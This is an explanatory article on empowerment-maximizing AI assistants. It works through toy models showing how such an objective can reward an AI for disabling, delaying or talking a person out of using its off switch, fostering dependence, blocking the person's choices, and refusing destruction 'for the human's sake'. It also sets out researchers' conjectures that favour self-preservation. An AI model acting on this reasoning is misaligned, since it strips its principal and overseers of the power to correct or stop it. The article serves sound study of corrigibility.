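# Why an empowerment-maximizing assistant may resist being shut down

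## Helping a person by widening their options

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system whose objective is to increase how much one particular person can bring about by their own actions. The assistant serves this person, called its principal, who may switch it off. It unlocks doors, clears obstacles and keeps out of the way without trying to find out what the principal wants, because someone with many possible futures can probably reach the one they want. Researchers in robotics and game design took up the idea in the mid-2010s, and it has since become one of several proposals in AI safety for building helpful machines without first writing down human values. But a good assistant helps keep the principal's options open, so switching it off can leave them with fewer options, and an AI that scores its actions by those options may then score shutdown as a loss.

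### Why leave the person's goals out

The usual way to build an assistant is to have it infer a person's goal and then help with it. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, the system observes what a person does and looks for the reward function (a numerical score over outcomes) that best explains it. In an assistance game, a related model, a human and a machine both work to raise the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is.

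Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that an assistance game presupposes a true utility function that the machine could in principle identify. People's goals change, and even while they stay the same, behaviour is not enough to determine them. For example, a man who walks past a bakery every morning without going in may dislike bread, may love it but be on a diet, or may never have noticed the shop. Each explanation combines a goal with an account of how he decides, and all three predict the same behaviour, so watching him for a hundred more mornings would not show which is right. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people often pursue their own goals poorly or do not know what those goals are, and that a system that optimizes a slightly wrong reward function can do serious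 harm.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a small simulation to show how an agent can fail to correct a wrong guess about a person's goal. A simulated person stands in a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move, and an agent that can move the blocks does not know where the person is heading. An agent that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no new evidence, so it never corrected its guess. An agent that considered only how many places the person could reach would have moved the block away. Goal inference did work better in the simulation when the list of candidate goals was short and contained the right one. The case for leaving goals out therefore depends on how rarely that condition holds outside the simulation.

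Jacob Cannell goes further in the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He starts from instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different aims to call for the same means, such as wealth, health and knowledge. If nearly all long-term aims converge, he argues, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us." One reader objected in the comments that such an AI would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell granted that a long view favours saving over spending, and suggested using learned human values for the short term, which means the AI would still have to infer some human goals.

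Even if the assistant doesn't know a person's goals, it still needs to know a good deal about the person. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, note that a robot must be able to pick out the human in its surroundings and know which actions the person can take and what they can perceive. Heitzig and Potham also give their AI a model of how people would behave if they held each possible goal. The approach does not require a belief about which goal a person actually has.

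### Empowerment in bits

The measure comes from research on animals and robots. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one quantity that any organism could seek, instead of the specific ones that biologists and engineers usually name, such as sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee or money for a person. Having more of any of these gives the organism more options, so they set out to measure options. Counting the available actions would be inadequate, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions.

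Their solution was to treat acting as a kind of signalling. The agent's actions are the message sent, what its sensors register some time later is the message received, and the world is the channel between the two. Information theory already had a name for the most information that a channel can carry, its capacity, and Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of this one:

$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

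Here $A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last action. The term $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that reading. It equals $H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A_t^n)$, where $H$ is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences. Empowerment therefore depends on which actions are available to the agent, regardless of which ones it takes. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff but has no tendency to jump.

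When an agent can bring about each of $k$ distinct outcomes with certainty, the formula reduces to $\log_2 k$. Suppose a woman is locked in a room, and the only outcome of interest for now is which room she is in one minute later. She will be in the same room whatever she does, so there is one possible outcome and her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If an AI unlocks the door and puts three other rooms within a minute's walk, she can choose among four outcomes, and her empowerment rises to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The full formula gives the same figure. If she picks each room with probability one quarter, her destination is uncertain by 2 bits, and knowing her choice removes all of that uncertainty. The AI has raised her empowerment without any information about which room she prefers.

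Opening a door does not always widen a person's options. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors, one of them too small for the person and another leading to a place that a different door already serves. Opening either of these adds nothing. A door's reliability also matters. If the woman's door leads to a single corridor and always opens, she has 1 bit of empowerment, because she can either stay or go. If the lock sticks half the time, she has only about 0.32 bits. She loses more than half because her position no longer always shows what she chose. When she is still in the room, she may have decided to stay or the lock may have stuck.

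The example depends on what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reader who can turn a page with either hand. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in the hands matters too. They count outcomes as different when the agent's own sensors can distinguish them. Later authors have mostly replaced the sensor reading with the state of the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, measure the channel capacity from a person's actions to the whole course of later states. They also let the person react to events along the way, whereas the 2005 definition fixes the sequence of actions in advance. In a world without chance, their measure equals $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable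 courses of events.

Either version can count differences between outcomes that matter to no one. If the locked room had ten lamps, each with its own switch, and each pattern of light counted as an outcome, the woman would have 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits. The open door was worth 2 bits, so an assistant that had to choose between the lamps and the door would install the lamps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an empowerment maximizer can prefer an interface with wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal to one through which the person could attain any goal they might hold.

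The designer's other decision is the horizon, which is how far ahead the AI counts the person's power. The designer can set it with a cut-off, such as the $n$ in the formula, or with a discount factor that gives later times less weight. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, a 2017 interview, Christoph Salge recalls a video-game companion that looked only a few steps ahead and occasionally shot the player it was supposed to help. The player had health points to spare, so losing one didn't change what the player could do within those few steps. A longer horizon would have included the effect of that loss. It would also include other distant effects, including what the person could do later with or without the assistant.

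### From an agent's own options to someone else's

In the 2005 definition, an agent acts to increase its own empowerment. An assistant instead ranks its actions by another agent's empowerment, measured as channel capacity. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) took an early step toward this in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, with a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. The companion maximized a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), its own empowerment (0.2), and its influence over what the player perceives (0.3). They included the companion's own empowerment because one of its duties was to secure its own existence so that it could support the player in the long term.

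Salge and Polani trace the core of the version for robots to a 2014 paper they wrote with Cornelius Glackin, two years before the game companion. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed that a robot maximize a combination of three quantities: its own empowerment, the human's empowerment, and "transfer empowerment" from human to robot, which is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. Transfer empowerment rewards a robot for staying where the human can affect it and for responding predictably. Du and colleagues simplified the objective to an ordinary reward for general matters such as avoiding collisions, plus the human's empowerment multiplied by a weight. Channel capacity is slow to compute, so in their work with human users they substituted a rough proxy, the spread of the final states of simulated runs.

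Myers and colleagues maximize what they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^{H};\, s^{+} \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the human's action at time $t$, $s_t$ is the present state, $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives distant times less weight. The sum makes the assistant prepare for later moments as well as the present one. The mutual information is calculated from how the human and the assistant actually behave, without maximizing over possible behaviour. This makes it easier to estimate from data, but it also means that an action the human never takes contributes nothing, however much it would change.

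Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, share the aim of these projects but use a different measure. Their human power metric is based on how many possible goals a fallible person could attain, and how reliably.

### Switches, pauses and corrigibility

Shutdown means any step the principal takes to stop the AI from acting. Salge and Polani describe the "kill switch" as the default safety device in robotics but find it crude, since a robot that halts halfway through a vital task may cause the harm the switch was meant to prevent. In one of their simulations, the robot stops whenever the human comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is somewhat higher in a ring around the human at that distance, because the human can control whether the robot moves by stepping forward or back. The switch therefore gives the person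 more options, though using it may remove options the robot was providing.

Corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets its principal correct it, change it or switch it off, and does not work against this. The word covers more than shutdown, but shutdown is the plainest test of it. Suppose that the woman's assistant now holds her door open and that a switch on the wall turns the assistant off. The assistant could do one of four things about the switch:

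- leave it alone, so that it works when she presses it;
- disable it, for instance by cutting the wire or by running a copy of itself on another machine;
- delay its effect, for instance by finishing the current job before it powers down;
- act so that she does not use it, for instance by talking her out of it or by hiding a fault that would have made her reach for it.

An assistant is corrigible in this respect only if it leaves the off switch alone. It can resist shutdown by disabling the switch, delaying it, or acting beforehand to make its use less likely. The third is the hardest to recognize, because an assistant that does its work well also makes shutdown less likely. Such an action is resistance only if the lower chance of shutdown was part of the reason for it, and an observer may be unable to tell. An AI that ranks its actions by their predicted effect on a person's future options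 will take the chance of shutdown into account whenever shutdown would change those options, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

A shutdown is a pause if the person can restart the system and destruction if they cannot, whatever the state of the hardware. If the company that made the assistant keeps a perfect copy that the woman has no way to obtain, then for her the assistant has been destroyed. After a pause, she can still do everything she could do with its help, once she has waited and put in whatever effort the restart takes.

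Supporters of empowerment disagree about how much corrigibility matters. Cannell argues that it is useful only if an AI starts out with the wrong objective, and unnecessary if human empowerment is already a sufficient one. Heitzig and Potham regard corrigibility as desirable and expect it to emerge from their objective without being required separately. Both positions are weaker if the objective itself favours an AI that stays on.

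A useful AI widens a person's options and switching it off narrows them, so an objective of widening those options may reward the AI for resisting shutdown. Researchers differ on whether a better measure of the person's power could remove this reward or whether the acceptance of shutdown must come from somewhere else. Heitzig and Potham rely on a better measure, and they expect an AI using it to permit pausing. In a rival account, based on a two-player model called the off-switch game, the AI leaves the decision to the human because it is unsure what the human wants, which makes human preferences central again. Other researchers would have the AI protect the person's power to correct it ahead of the person's other options, or would give shutdown its own rule, outside the objective of helping.

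## The argument that such an assistant will guard itself against shutdown

Many goals give an AI a reason to keep running, even when they don't include its own survival. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives the general argument. If someone presses the shutdown button, an AI that is optimizing for some goal will stop doing so, and it therefore expects to do worse on that goal. It can do better by preventing anyone from pressing the button.

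An empowerment-maximizing assistant might seem to be an exception. Its goal is a person's control over what happens, and a working off switch is one of the things the person controls. The argument that it is no exception has five premises:

- The AI widens the person's options while it runs.
- Switching it off narrows them, permanently or for a long time.
- The AI counts the person's later options as well as the present ones.
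- It predicts some chance that the person will use the switch.
- It can lower that chance without taking away much else.

When all five hold, the assistant can raise its score by interfering with the switch, even though that score measures only the person's own power. The argument would still apply if the assistant of the woman in the locked room counted only how many rooms she can reach, this week and in later weeks.

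### What the switch adds and what pressing it removes

In Salge and Polani's simulation of a robot that halts near the human, the robot's own empowerment starts to fall exactly where the human's influence over the robot rises, and it is zero inside the stopping distance. They explain that control over a shared thing, here the robot's position, is limited, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Leaving the robot's own empowerment out of the objective would not remove the conflict, because the option of pressing the switch adds to the human's empowerment now, but losing the robot's help would reduce it later.

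To compare the two effects, suppose the woman can reach eight outcomes at each step with her assistant running, and two others with it off, such as an evening with no machine listening. If the switch works, she can reach all ten, and her empowerment is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. If the assistant disables the switch, she can reach only the first eight, and her empowerment is 3 bits. The working switch adds about 0.32 bits to her empowerment now, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead leaves it alone.

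Suppose instead that the assistant adds up her empowerment over ten steps. After each step there is a 10% chance that she switches it off for good, and it must decide at the start whether to disable the switch. If it does, she has 3 bits at every step, or 30 in total. If it doesn't, she has 3.32 bits at each step while the assistant runs and 1 bit at each step afterwards. That amounts to 1 bit at every step, plus another 2.32 bits whenever the assistant is still running:

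$$10 \times 1 + 2.32 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^9) \approx 10 + 2.32 \times 6.51 \approx 25.1$$

Disabling the switch wins by about 5 bits. The two choices come out equal when the chance of shutdown is about 3.4% per step, and below that the assistant keeps the switch. At 10%, the result depends on how far ahead it looks:

| Steps counted | Total bits, switch working | Total bits, switch disabled | Better choice by this score |
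|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3 | Keep the switch |
| 3 | 9.29 | 9 | Keep the switch |
| 4 | 11.99 | 12 | Disable it |
| 10 | 25.1 | 30 | Disable it |

Over a hundred steps the break-even chance falls to about 0.3% per step. A discount factor produces the same pattern as a cut-off. Let $a$ be the bits that the switch adds while the assistant runs, $d$ the gap between the person's power with the assistant and her baseline power, $p$ the chance of permanent shutdown per step, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Over an unlimited future, the assistant keeps the switch only if

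$$p < \frac{a}{d} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.32 and $d$ is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 1.8% per step, and with 0.99 it is about 0.16%. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the limit approaches zero, so an AI that gives the far future nearly full weight will disable even a switch that the person is very unlikely to use.

### Dropping the premises one at a time

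If the assistant does not widen the person's options, the incentive to resist shutdown disappears. Suppose the woman could reach only two outcomes with the assistant on and two others with it off. A working switch would then give her 2 bits of empowerment until she pressed it and 1 bit afterwards, while a disabled switch would give her 1 bit throughout. The assistant would keep the switch whatever the chance of shutdown. But the assistant relies on its own estimate of its usefulness, so one that overrates its help will guard itself even when it is getting in her way.

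Switching off a useful assistant does not always narrow the person's options. If its only job was to unlock a door that now stays open, the person loses no options by turning it off. The same is true if an equally good replacement arrives at once. The length of the shutdown also matters. If each press in the ten-step example turned the assistant off for only one step, keeping the switch would give about 31 bits, compared with 30 bits for disabling the switch.

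A designer could remove the incentive by making the AI short-sighted, but that would also make it a worse assistant. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a simple grid world helped another agent, the leader, without knowing its goal. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it got out of the way and let the leader collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it stood in the leader's path, because entering the tunnel would have temporarily left the leader with fewer moves. Salge and Polani likewise expect a short-sighted robot to stop a bullet but to miss actions that are unwelcome now and beneficial later. They compare such actions to environmental law, which limits what people may do today to prevent long-term damage. An AI that reasons this way could also see people's freedom to switch it off as worth limiting.

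In 2017 Salge told Quanta Magazine that the method was hard to use on real robots mainly because empowerment is difficult to compute far ahead in a rich environment. The early assistants therefore had short horizons, and faster computation would remove that limit.

The AI's forecast of what the person will do matters as much as its horizon. If the assistant in the example put the chance that the person presses the switch at zero, keeping the switch would give 33 bits, and the assistant would have no reason to touch it. Salge and his colleagues saw the effect of a pessimistic forecast in their video game. They had programmed a computer-controlled companion to assume that the player acted at random. Because this meant the player might shoot it at any moment, the companion kept out of the line of fire. They solved this with what they called a trust assumption, in which the companion assumes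 that the player will do nothing that removes the companion's empowerment.

A designer could give an assistant the same assumption about its off switch. The assistant would then leave the switch alone because of a belief that may well be false. People who install a switch usually mean to use it in some circumstances, and an assistant that learned this from experience would regain the incentive to guard itself against shutdown. Until then, it would also have no reason to prepare the person to manage without it.

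The assistant must also be able to guard the switch without reducing the woman's empowerment by more than the risk of shutdown does. Suppose it could protect the switch only by closing off a part of the building that contains four of her eight outcomes. She would then have 2 bits at every step, or 20 over ten steps, so the assistant would do better to accept the risk of shutdown, which gives a total of 25 bits. Putting the switch out of the assistant's reach makes it harder to disable, but the assistant may still be able to talk the woman out of pressing it.

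### Usefulness and dependence

The more useful an assistant is, the more its objective rewards resisting shutdown, even if the objective itself stays the same. Suppose a better assistant gives the woman 64 outcomes instead of eight. She now loses 5 bits per step when it is switched off, instead of 2, and the two outcomes she can reach only with the assistant off add just 0.04 bits to the 6 she already has. Over ten steps, the break-even chance of shutdown drops from 3.4% to about 0.2% per step.

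Heitzig and Potham use their own metric of human power and still find, in a model with a pause button and a destroy button, that the AI's resistance grows with the chance that a button will be used and with the gap between the person's power with and without the AI. They expect their AI to "protect its own existence and functionality", and sometimes to refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They leave open whether this is a defect, because the AI would refuse only when refusing increased human power as measured by their objective, but this will reassure only people who already trust that measure.

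A person who relies on an assistant for years may become less able to manage alone. If the woman forgets how the locks work and can reach only one outcome instead of two with the assistant off, her baseline power falls from 1 bit to zero, and the break-even chance falls from 3.4% to about 1.2%. In an earlier version of their model, Heitzig and Potham found that with a small chance of either button being pressed, disabling both is worthwhile only if the person has very little power without the robot, which is true of a very dependent person.

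Dependence also makes the person less likely to press the switch. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an agent that obeys every shutdown instruction can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant human then has no need to shut it down. Suppose that the woman's dependence cuts the chance of a press from 10% to 1% per step. Keeping the switch now gives about 30.3 bits over ten steps, compared with 25.1 when she was independent and 30 with the switch disabled. By this score, letting her become dependent while the switch still works is slightly better than disabling it.

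The assistant does not always gain from dependence. If the chance of shutdown stays at 10% whatever it does, the loss of her skills reduces the total from 25 bits to about 21, so the assistant has a reason to help her keep them. But once it has disabled the switch, the total is 30 bits whether or not she can manage alone. For this reason, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that at each step it may stop working, temporarily or for good, so that what the person can do without it counts again. They present this as an addition to their objective, which does not by itself reward reducing people's dependence on the AI.

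### Self-preservation for the human's sake

Salge and Polani arrived at a similar prediction in 2017 and presented it as a strength of empowerment. They were looking for a mathematical counterpart to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. They matched each law with a quantity: the human's empowerment, the human's influence over the robot, and the robot's empowerment. They then conjectured that the human's empowerment alone might be enough. They suggested that a robot maximizing only this quantity, with a good enough model of the future, could predict that it had to stay functional to prevent later harm to the human.

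Salge and Polani did not test this conjecture in a simulation, but they gave two examples to support it. In the first, from the video game, enemies threatened the companion and the player at the same moment. The companion saved itself first, so the player suffered a minor injury before it dealt with the player's attackers. Salge and Polani argue that this may well have been in the player's interest, since a companion can be worth more than one life point. In the second, a thought experiment, a robot must either scratch one human or allow the destruction of every peaceful robot on earth. A strict reading of Asimov's laws forbids the scratch. A robot that considered human empowerment over a long period would scratch the human, because many more people would come to harm without robots.

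In both cases the danger comes from somebody other than the person the robot serves, but the calculation gives the same answer when that person is the one trying to switch the robot off. Asimov's order of priority offers some protection here, because a robot must obey an order to shut down even at the cost of its own existence, unless obeying would let a human come to harm. Under the conjecture, obedience and self-preservation are both means to the human's future empowerment, so neither has a fixed priority over the other. The robot would obey the order only if doing so gave the human more empowerment overall than refusing.

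### Power that the person never gets to spend

The same reasoning applies to any action that leaves a person with fewer options. Buying a house uses up savings that could have bought many other things, and making a promise rules out actions that would break it. An AI that maximizes a person's power may therefore never let them take such actions.

The agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff is safe at the edge because it decides for itself whether to jump. Salge and Polani add that if the ground is unreliable, the agent will keep back a little, because it can't be sure of not falling. An assistant that maximizes another person's empowerment always faces this kind of uncertainty, because it doesn't control whether she jumps. Her decision puts total empowerment at risk in the same way as loose ground, which gives the assistant a reason to put up a fence.

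Blocking an action reduces the person's empowerment, measured in bits, because it puts an outcome out of their reach. The objective therefore favours blocking an action only when the expected loss if the person takes it exceeds the present value of leaving it available. As with the off switch, this happens when the horizon is long and there is a substantial chance that the person will take the action. One might object that a person who can never use a power does not have it, and a measure could reflect this by including what the person would attain if they had some other goal.

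Unlike a fence, persuasion leaves the person able to shut the assistant down but makes them less likely to do so. The reader who complained to Cannell about never spending his resources also predicted that such an AI would try to persuade him to want power for its own sake, or rewrite him so that he did. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to create wealth for the reader directly, and would have no incentive to change his long-term goals. But he conceded that it might have an incentive to change how much weight the person gives to the future.

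Stephen Zhao, another commenter, pointed to people who deliberately give up options for a time, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. He also cited the experiments by Du and colleagues with Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot must land a spacecraft gently. When the software copilot gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell attributed the hovering to a short horizon. He argued that a copilot with a longer horizon would land if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead after a safe landing.

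That answer deals with the lander but makes the problem of saving worse. Zhao wrote that the AI is myopic if the cut-off is too early, and "always gets you to hoard more money" if it is too late. A fixed period also creates odd behaviour around its end. Suppose the assistant in the ten-step example could disable the switch and restore it later, instead of deciding once at the start. It would leave the switch working only in the last two steps. If the ten steps were always counted from the present moment, those last two would never arrive, and the switch would stay disabled. Zhao concluded that human empowerment is not a safe target to maximize, even if it is carefully defined.

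### Cannell's proposal and the long view

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the most ambitious case for the objective. In Cannell's account, a selfish AI and an altruistic one can share nearly all of their design: both predict the future and estimate how much power an agent will have in it, and they differ only in which agent that is. His reason for thinking that power is the right thing to give people is a claim about planning in the long run:

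$$\lim_{\beta \to 1} f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t V(w_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is how much the person values that state, $P$ is how much power it gives them, $\beta$ is a discount factor, and $f$ is the plan that maximizes the sum inside it. As $\beta$ approaches 1, planning for the person's power and planning for what they value lead to nearly the same actions. Cannell says this holds for a wide class of values but not all.

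Cannell's argument that empowerment is a good substitute for what the person wants is strongest when $\beta$ is close to 1, which is also when an assistant will tolerate only the smallest chance of shutdown. A designer could make the assistant tolerate a greater chance of shutdown by lowering $\beta$, which shortens its horizon, but this would also weaken the case for using empowerment as the objective.

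Several readers pressed Cannell on what happens when a person wants less power. One imagined deciding to end her life after five hundred full years. Cannell answered that an AI optimizing only for her empowerment would not want her to give up, although she might by then be so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. A reader responded that if people have to overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they might validly want, the problem of corrigibility returns. Cannell denied that they would need to negotiate, because such an AI aims to give people more choice, including power over the AI itself.

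He is right that the objective rewards giving the person power over the AI. An assistant that reliably opens whichever door the woman asks for greatly increases what she can bring about. The command to shut down permanently is different, because having it available adds little to what she can bring about, and using it means she can no longer use any of the other commands. In the ten-step example it adds 0.32 bits to the 3 that the assistant otherwise provides, so an AI could give her every other kind of control and still withhold this one.

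Cannell also expects altruistic and selfish AIs to start out similarly, by improving themselves and acquiring power, so it would be very difficult to tell them apart by their words or actions. He suggests examining an AI's internal workings and testing it in simulated worlds. Without such tests, people would have the most reason to want a working off switch during this early period, when the AI would also have the most to lose by their measure because most of its useful work would still be ahead of it.

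He thinks the AI might eventually step down by itself. Once human minds run on computers, it may find that the best use of its own computing resources is to hand them over to people, and it would then have no further reason to exist. At that point, keeping the AI running no longer widens anyone's options, so the argument's premise no longer holds. The prediction gives no reason to expect the AI to accept shutdown while it is still useful.

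## The reply that a better measure of human power permits pausing

An AI could accept shutdown while it is still useful if the person can switch it back on. Heitzig and Potham expect this of an AI that maximizes their human power metric, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They write that such an AI "will likely allow being paused", though it will probably prevent its own destruction. Both predictions come from a model small enough to work through by hand, with a pause button and a destroy button.

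### Counting goals

A goal, for Heitzig and Potham, is a set of states of the world that a person might want, such as all the states in which she is in the garden. For each possible goal $g$, the AI predicts how she would act if she held it, and calculates her discounted chance of attaining it:

$$C(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_h^{\,T_g}\right]$$

Here $T_g$ is the number of steps until she first attains the goal, and $\gamma_h$ is a number just below 1 that makes slow goals count for less. A goal she has already attained counts as 1, and one she would never attain counts as 0. Her power, in bits, is

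$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta}$$

where the sum runs over all possible goals. If she can attain $k$ goals at once and for certain, the result is $\log_2 k$, the same as her empowerment.

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable goals count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2, partly for symmetry. With that value, her power is $\log_2 k$ if she fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs, and $-\log_2 k$ if chance alone decides. Four goals that she would attain half the time each add up to $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, the same as one goal she is certain to attain.

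How the human power metric treats delay will matter for pausing. In the earlier example, where the lock on the door to a single corridor sticks half the time, the woman had 0.32 bits of empowerment. Her power under the new metric is also 0.32 bits if she gets only one try. If she can keep trying and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, her power is 0.97 bits, almost as much as with a perfect lock, because she will get through eventually.

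The AI also accounts for her mistakes when it predicts her behaviour. Suppose she picks the option she wants 20 times as often as any particular wrong one. With 19 options, she gets what she wants about 53% of the time, and her power is 2.4 bits. With 100 options, she succeeds only 17% of the time, and her power drops to 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that the best menu for such a person has about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options. In this example $e^{\beta}$ is the ratio of 20, so an AI using their metric would offer her 19 options. An AI that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options.

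### Avoiding periods of low power

An AI that serves several people must weigh one person's power against another's. The rule in the 2026 paper favours the people who have the least power. At the setting that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, if two people have one bit each, no gain to one can justify taking the other's only bit.

They treat time in a similar way. Let $X = 2^I$ be the effective number of goals that the person can attain. With a single person, and the simplest of their settings for uncertainty, the AI tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

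$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} X_t^{\,\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The AI's own discount factor is $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly it avoids periods of low power. When $\alpha$ is −1, each step adds $1/X$ to the sum, and the AI prefers a smaller sum. Two steps at 3 bits each add $1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25$. A step at 5 bits followed by a step at 1 bit has the same total power but adds about 0.53, so the AI prefers the steady course. Heitzig and Potham's conditions on the metric would also have allowed a plain sum of bits over time. They chose this form instead to give the AI a reason to even out a person's power, which is low during a pause.

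### Confirmations and commitments

Two other predicted habits bear on shutdown. The first is asking for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the AI to do one of two things, A or B, and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The AI can obey the first order, or require the same order several times in a row and start again if the orders differ. With $\gamma_h$ at 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the AI asks once. Heitzig and Potham add that it will eventually obey, because a person whose orders never took effect could not attain the goals behind them.

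That calculation includes only the power the person has when the AI picks its procedure. The 2025 paper notes that an AI with a longer horizon would ask for confirmation more often, because the person keeps her power to choose for as long as the act is delayed. Destroying the AI is irreversible, and if the person ordered it, repeated requests for confirmation would be hard to tell apart from stalling.

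The second habit is making binding commitments. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that can do task A or task B for a person who has two buttons to press. If the AI commits to doing A when she presses one and B when she presses the other, she can have either, and her power is 1 bit. If it does A without waiting, her power is 0 bits. If it plans a response to each button but doesn't tell her which is which, she has to guess. Each goal then has a 50% chance of success, so her power is −1 bit when $\zeta = 2$. The AI does best by labelling the buttons, which it can do without guessing which task she wants.

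A commitment to honour the off switch would be valuable, but maximizing the metric does not by itself lead the AI to make one. In the revised paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that when the person is perfectly rational, the AI does best to commit to whatever it would have done anyway. If it was going to disable the switch, this result gives it no reason to promise otherwise.

### The pause and destroy buttons

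In the model, one person pursues various goals with or without an AI's help. Her power is $y$ when the AI is active and $x$, her baseline, when it is not. The AI has a pause button, which can also restart it, and a destroy button, which shuts it down permanently. Each working button adds one unit to her power, because pausing or destroying the AI is itself something she might want to do.

| State of the AI | Buttons that work | Person's power |
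|---|---|---|
| Active | None | $y$ |
| Active | Pause | $y+1$ |
| Active | Pause and destroy | $y+2$ |
| Paused | Pause | $x+1$ |
| Paused | Pause and destroy | $x+2$ |
| Destroyed | None | $x$ |

The AI can enable or disable buttons only while it is active. It expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ and to destroy it with probability $q$ whenever she can. Because its situation is the same each time it gets to choose, it settles on one of three policies: disable both buttons, enable only the pause button, or enable both. Their values are

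$$W_0 = -\frac{y^{\alpha}}{1-\gamma}$$

$$W_1 = -\frac{(1-\gamma p)(y+1)^{\alpha} + \gamma p\,(x+1)^{\alpha}}{1-\gamma}$$

$$W_2 = -\frac{(1-\gamma p)(y+2)^{\alpha} + \gamma p\,(x+2)^{\alpha} + \gamma q\, x^{\alpha}/(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

$W_0$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are all negative, and the AI picks the one closest to zero. If $y = 100$, $x = 90$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = -1$, with a 5% chance of a pause and a 1% chance of destruction, then $W_0$ is −1, $W_1$ is about −0.995 and $W_2$ is about −1.048, so the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

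When $x$ and $y$ are large and fairly close together, Heitzig and Potham find that enabling the pause button beats disabling both if roughly

$$\gamma p\,(y-x) < 1$$

In their numerical simulation, with the same $x$, $y$ and $\gamma$, the AI leaves the pause button enabled as long as $p$ is below about 1/11 (the exact limit with $\alpha = -1$ is 9.2%). It disables the destroy button unless the chance of that button being used is negligible. With $p$ at 1%, for instance, the equations give a limit on $q$ of about 0.08% per step.

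As the AI's horizon lengthens ($\gamma$ approaches 1), the limit on $q$ shrinks to zero, the same result as for the permanent off switch in the ten-step example, but the limit on $p$ hardly changes. A pause reduces the person's power while it lasts but does not take away the whole of a long future. Even a very farsighted AI can therefore tolerate some pausing, which is an improvement on an assistant that faces only permanent shutdown.

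### What the probability of a pause measures

The probability $p$ determines both how likely the person is to press the button and how soon she restarts the AI. The formula for $W_1$ describes an AI that is active now and paused at each later step with probability $p$, whether or not it was paused the step before. The present step contributes $(y+1)^{\alpha}$, and every later step contributes $(1-p)(y+1)^{\alpha} + p(x+1)^{\alpha}$ on average. Adding these up with the discount factor gives the formula above, in which $\gamma p$ is the discounted share of time that the AI spends paused.

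At the limit of 1/11, a pause lasts 1.1 steps on average. People who switch off a machine to find out what is wrong with it usually need longer, and long pauses can lead the AI to disable the button even when a press is unlikely. If the person has only a 1% chance of pausing the AI at each step but takes 20 steps on average to restart it, the AI would spend about 14% of its discounted time paused. That is above the limit of about 9%, so it would disable the button. If she took ten steps on average, the share would be about 8% and the AI would leave the button working.

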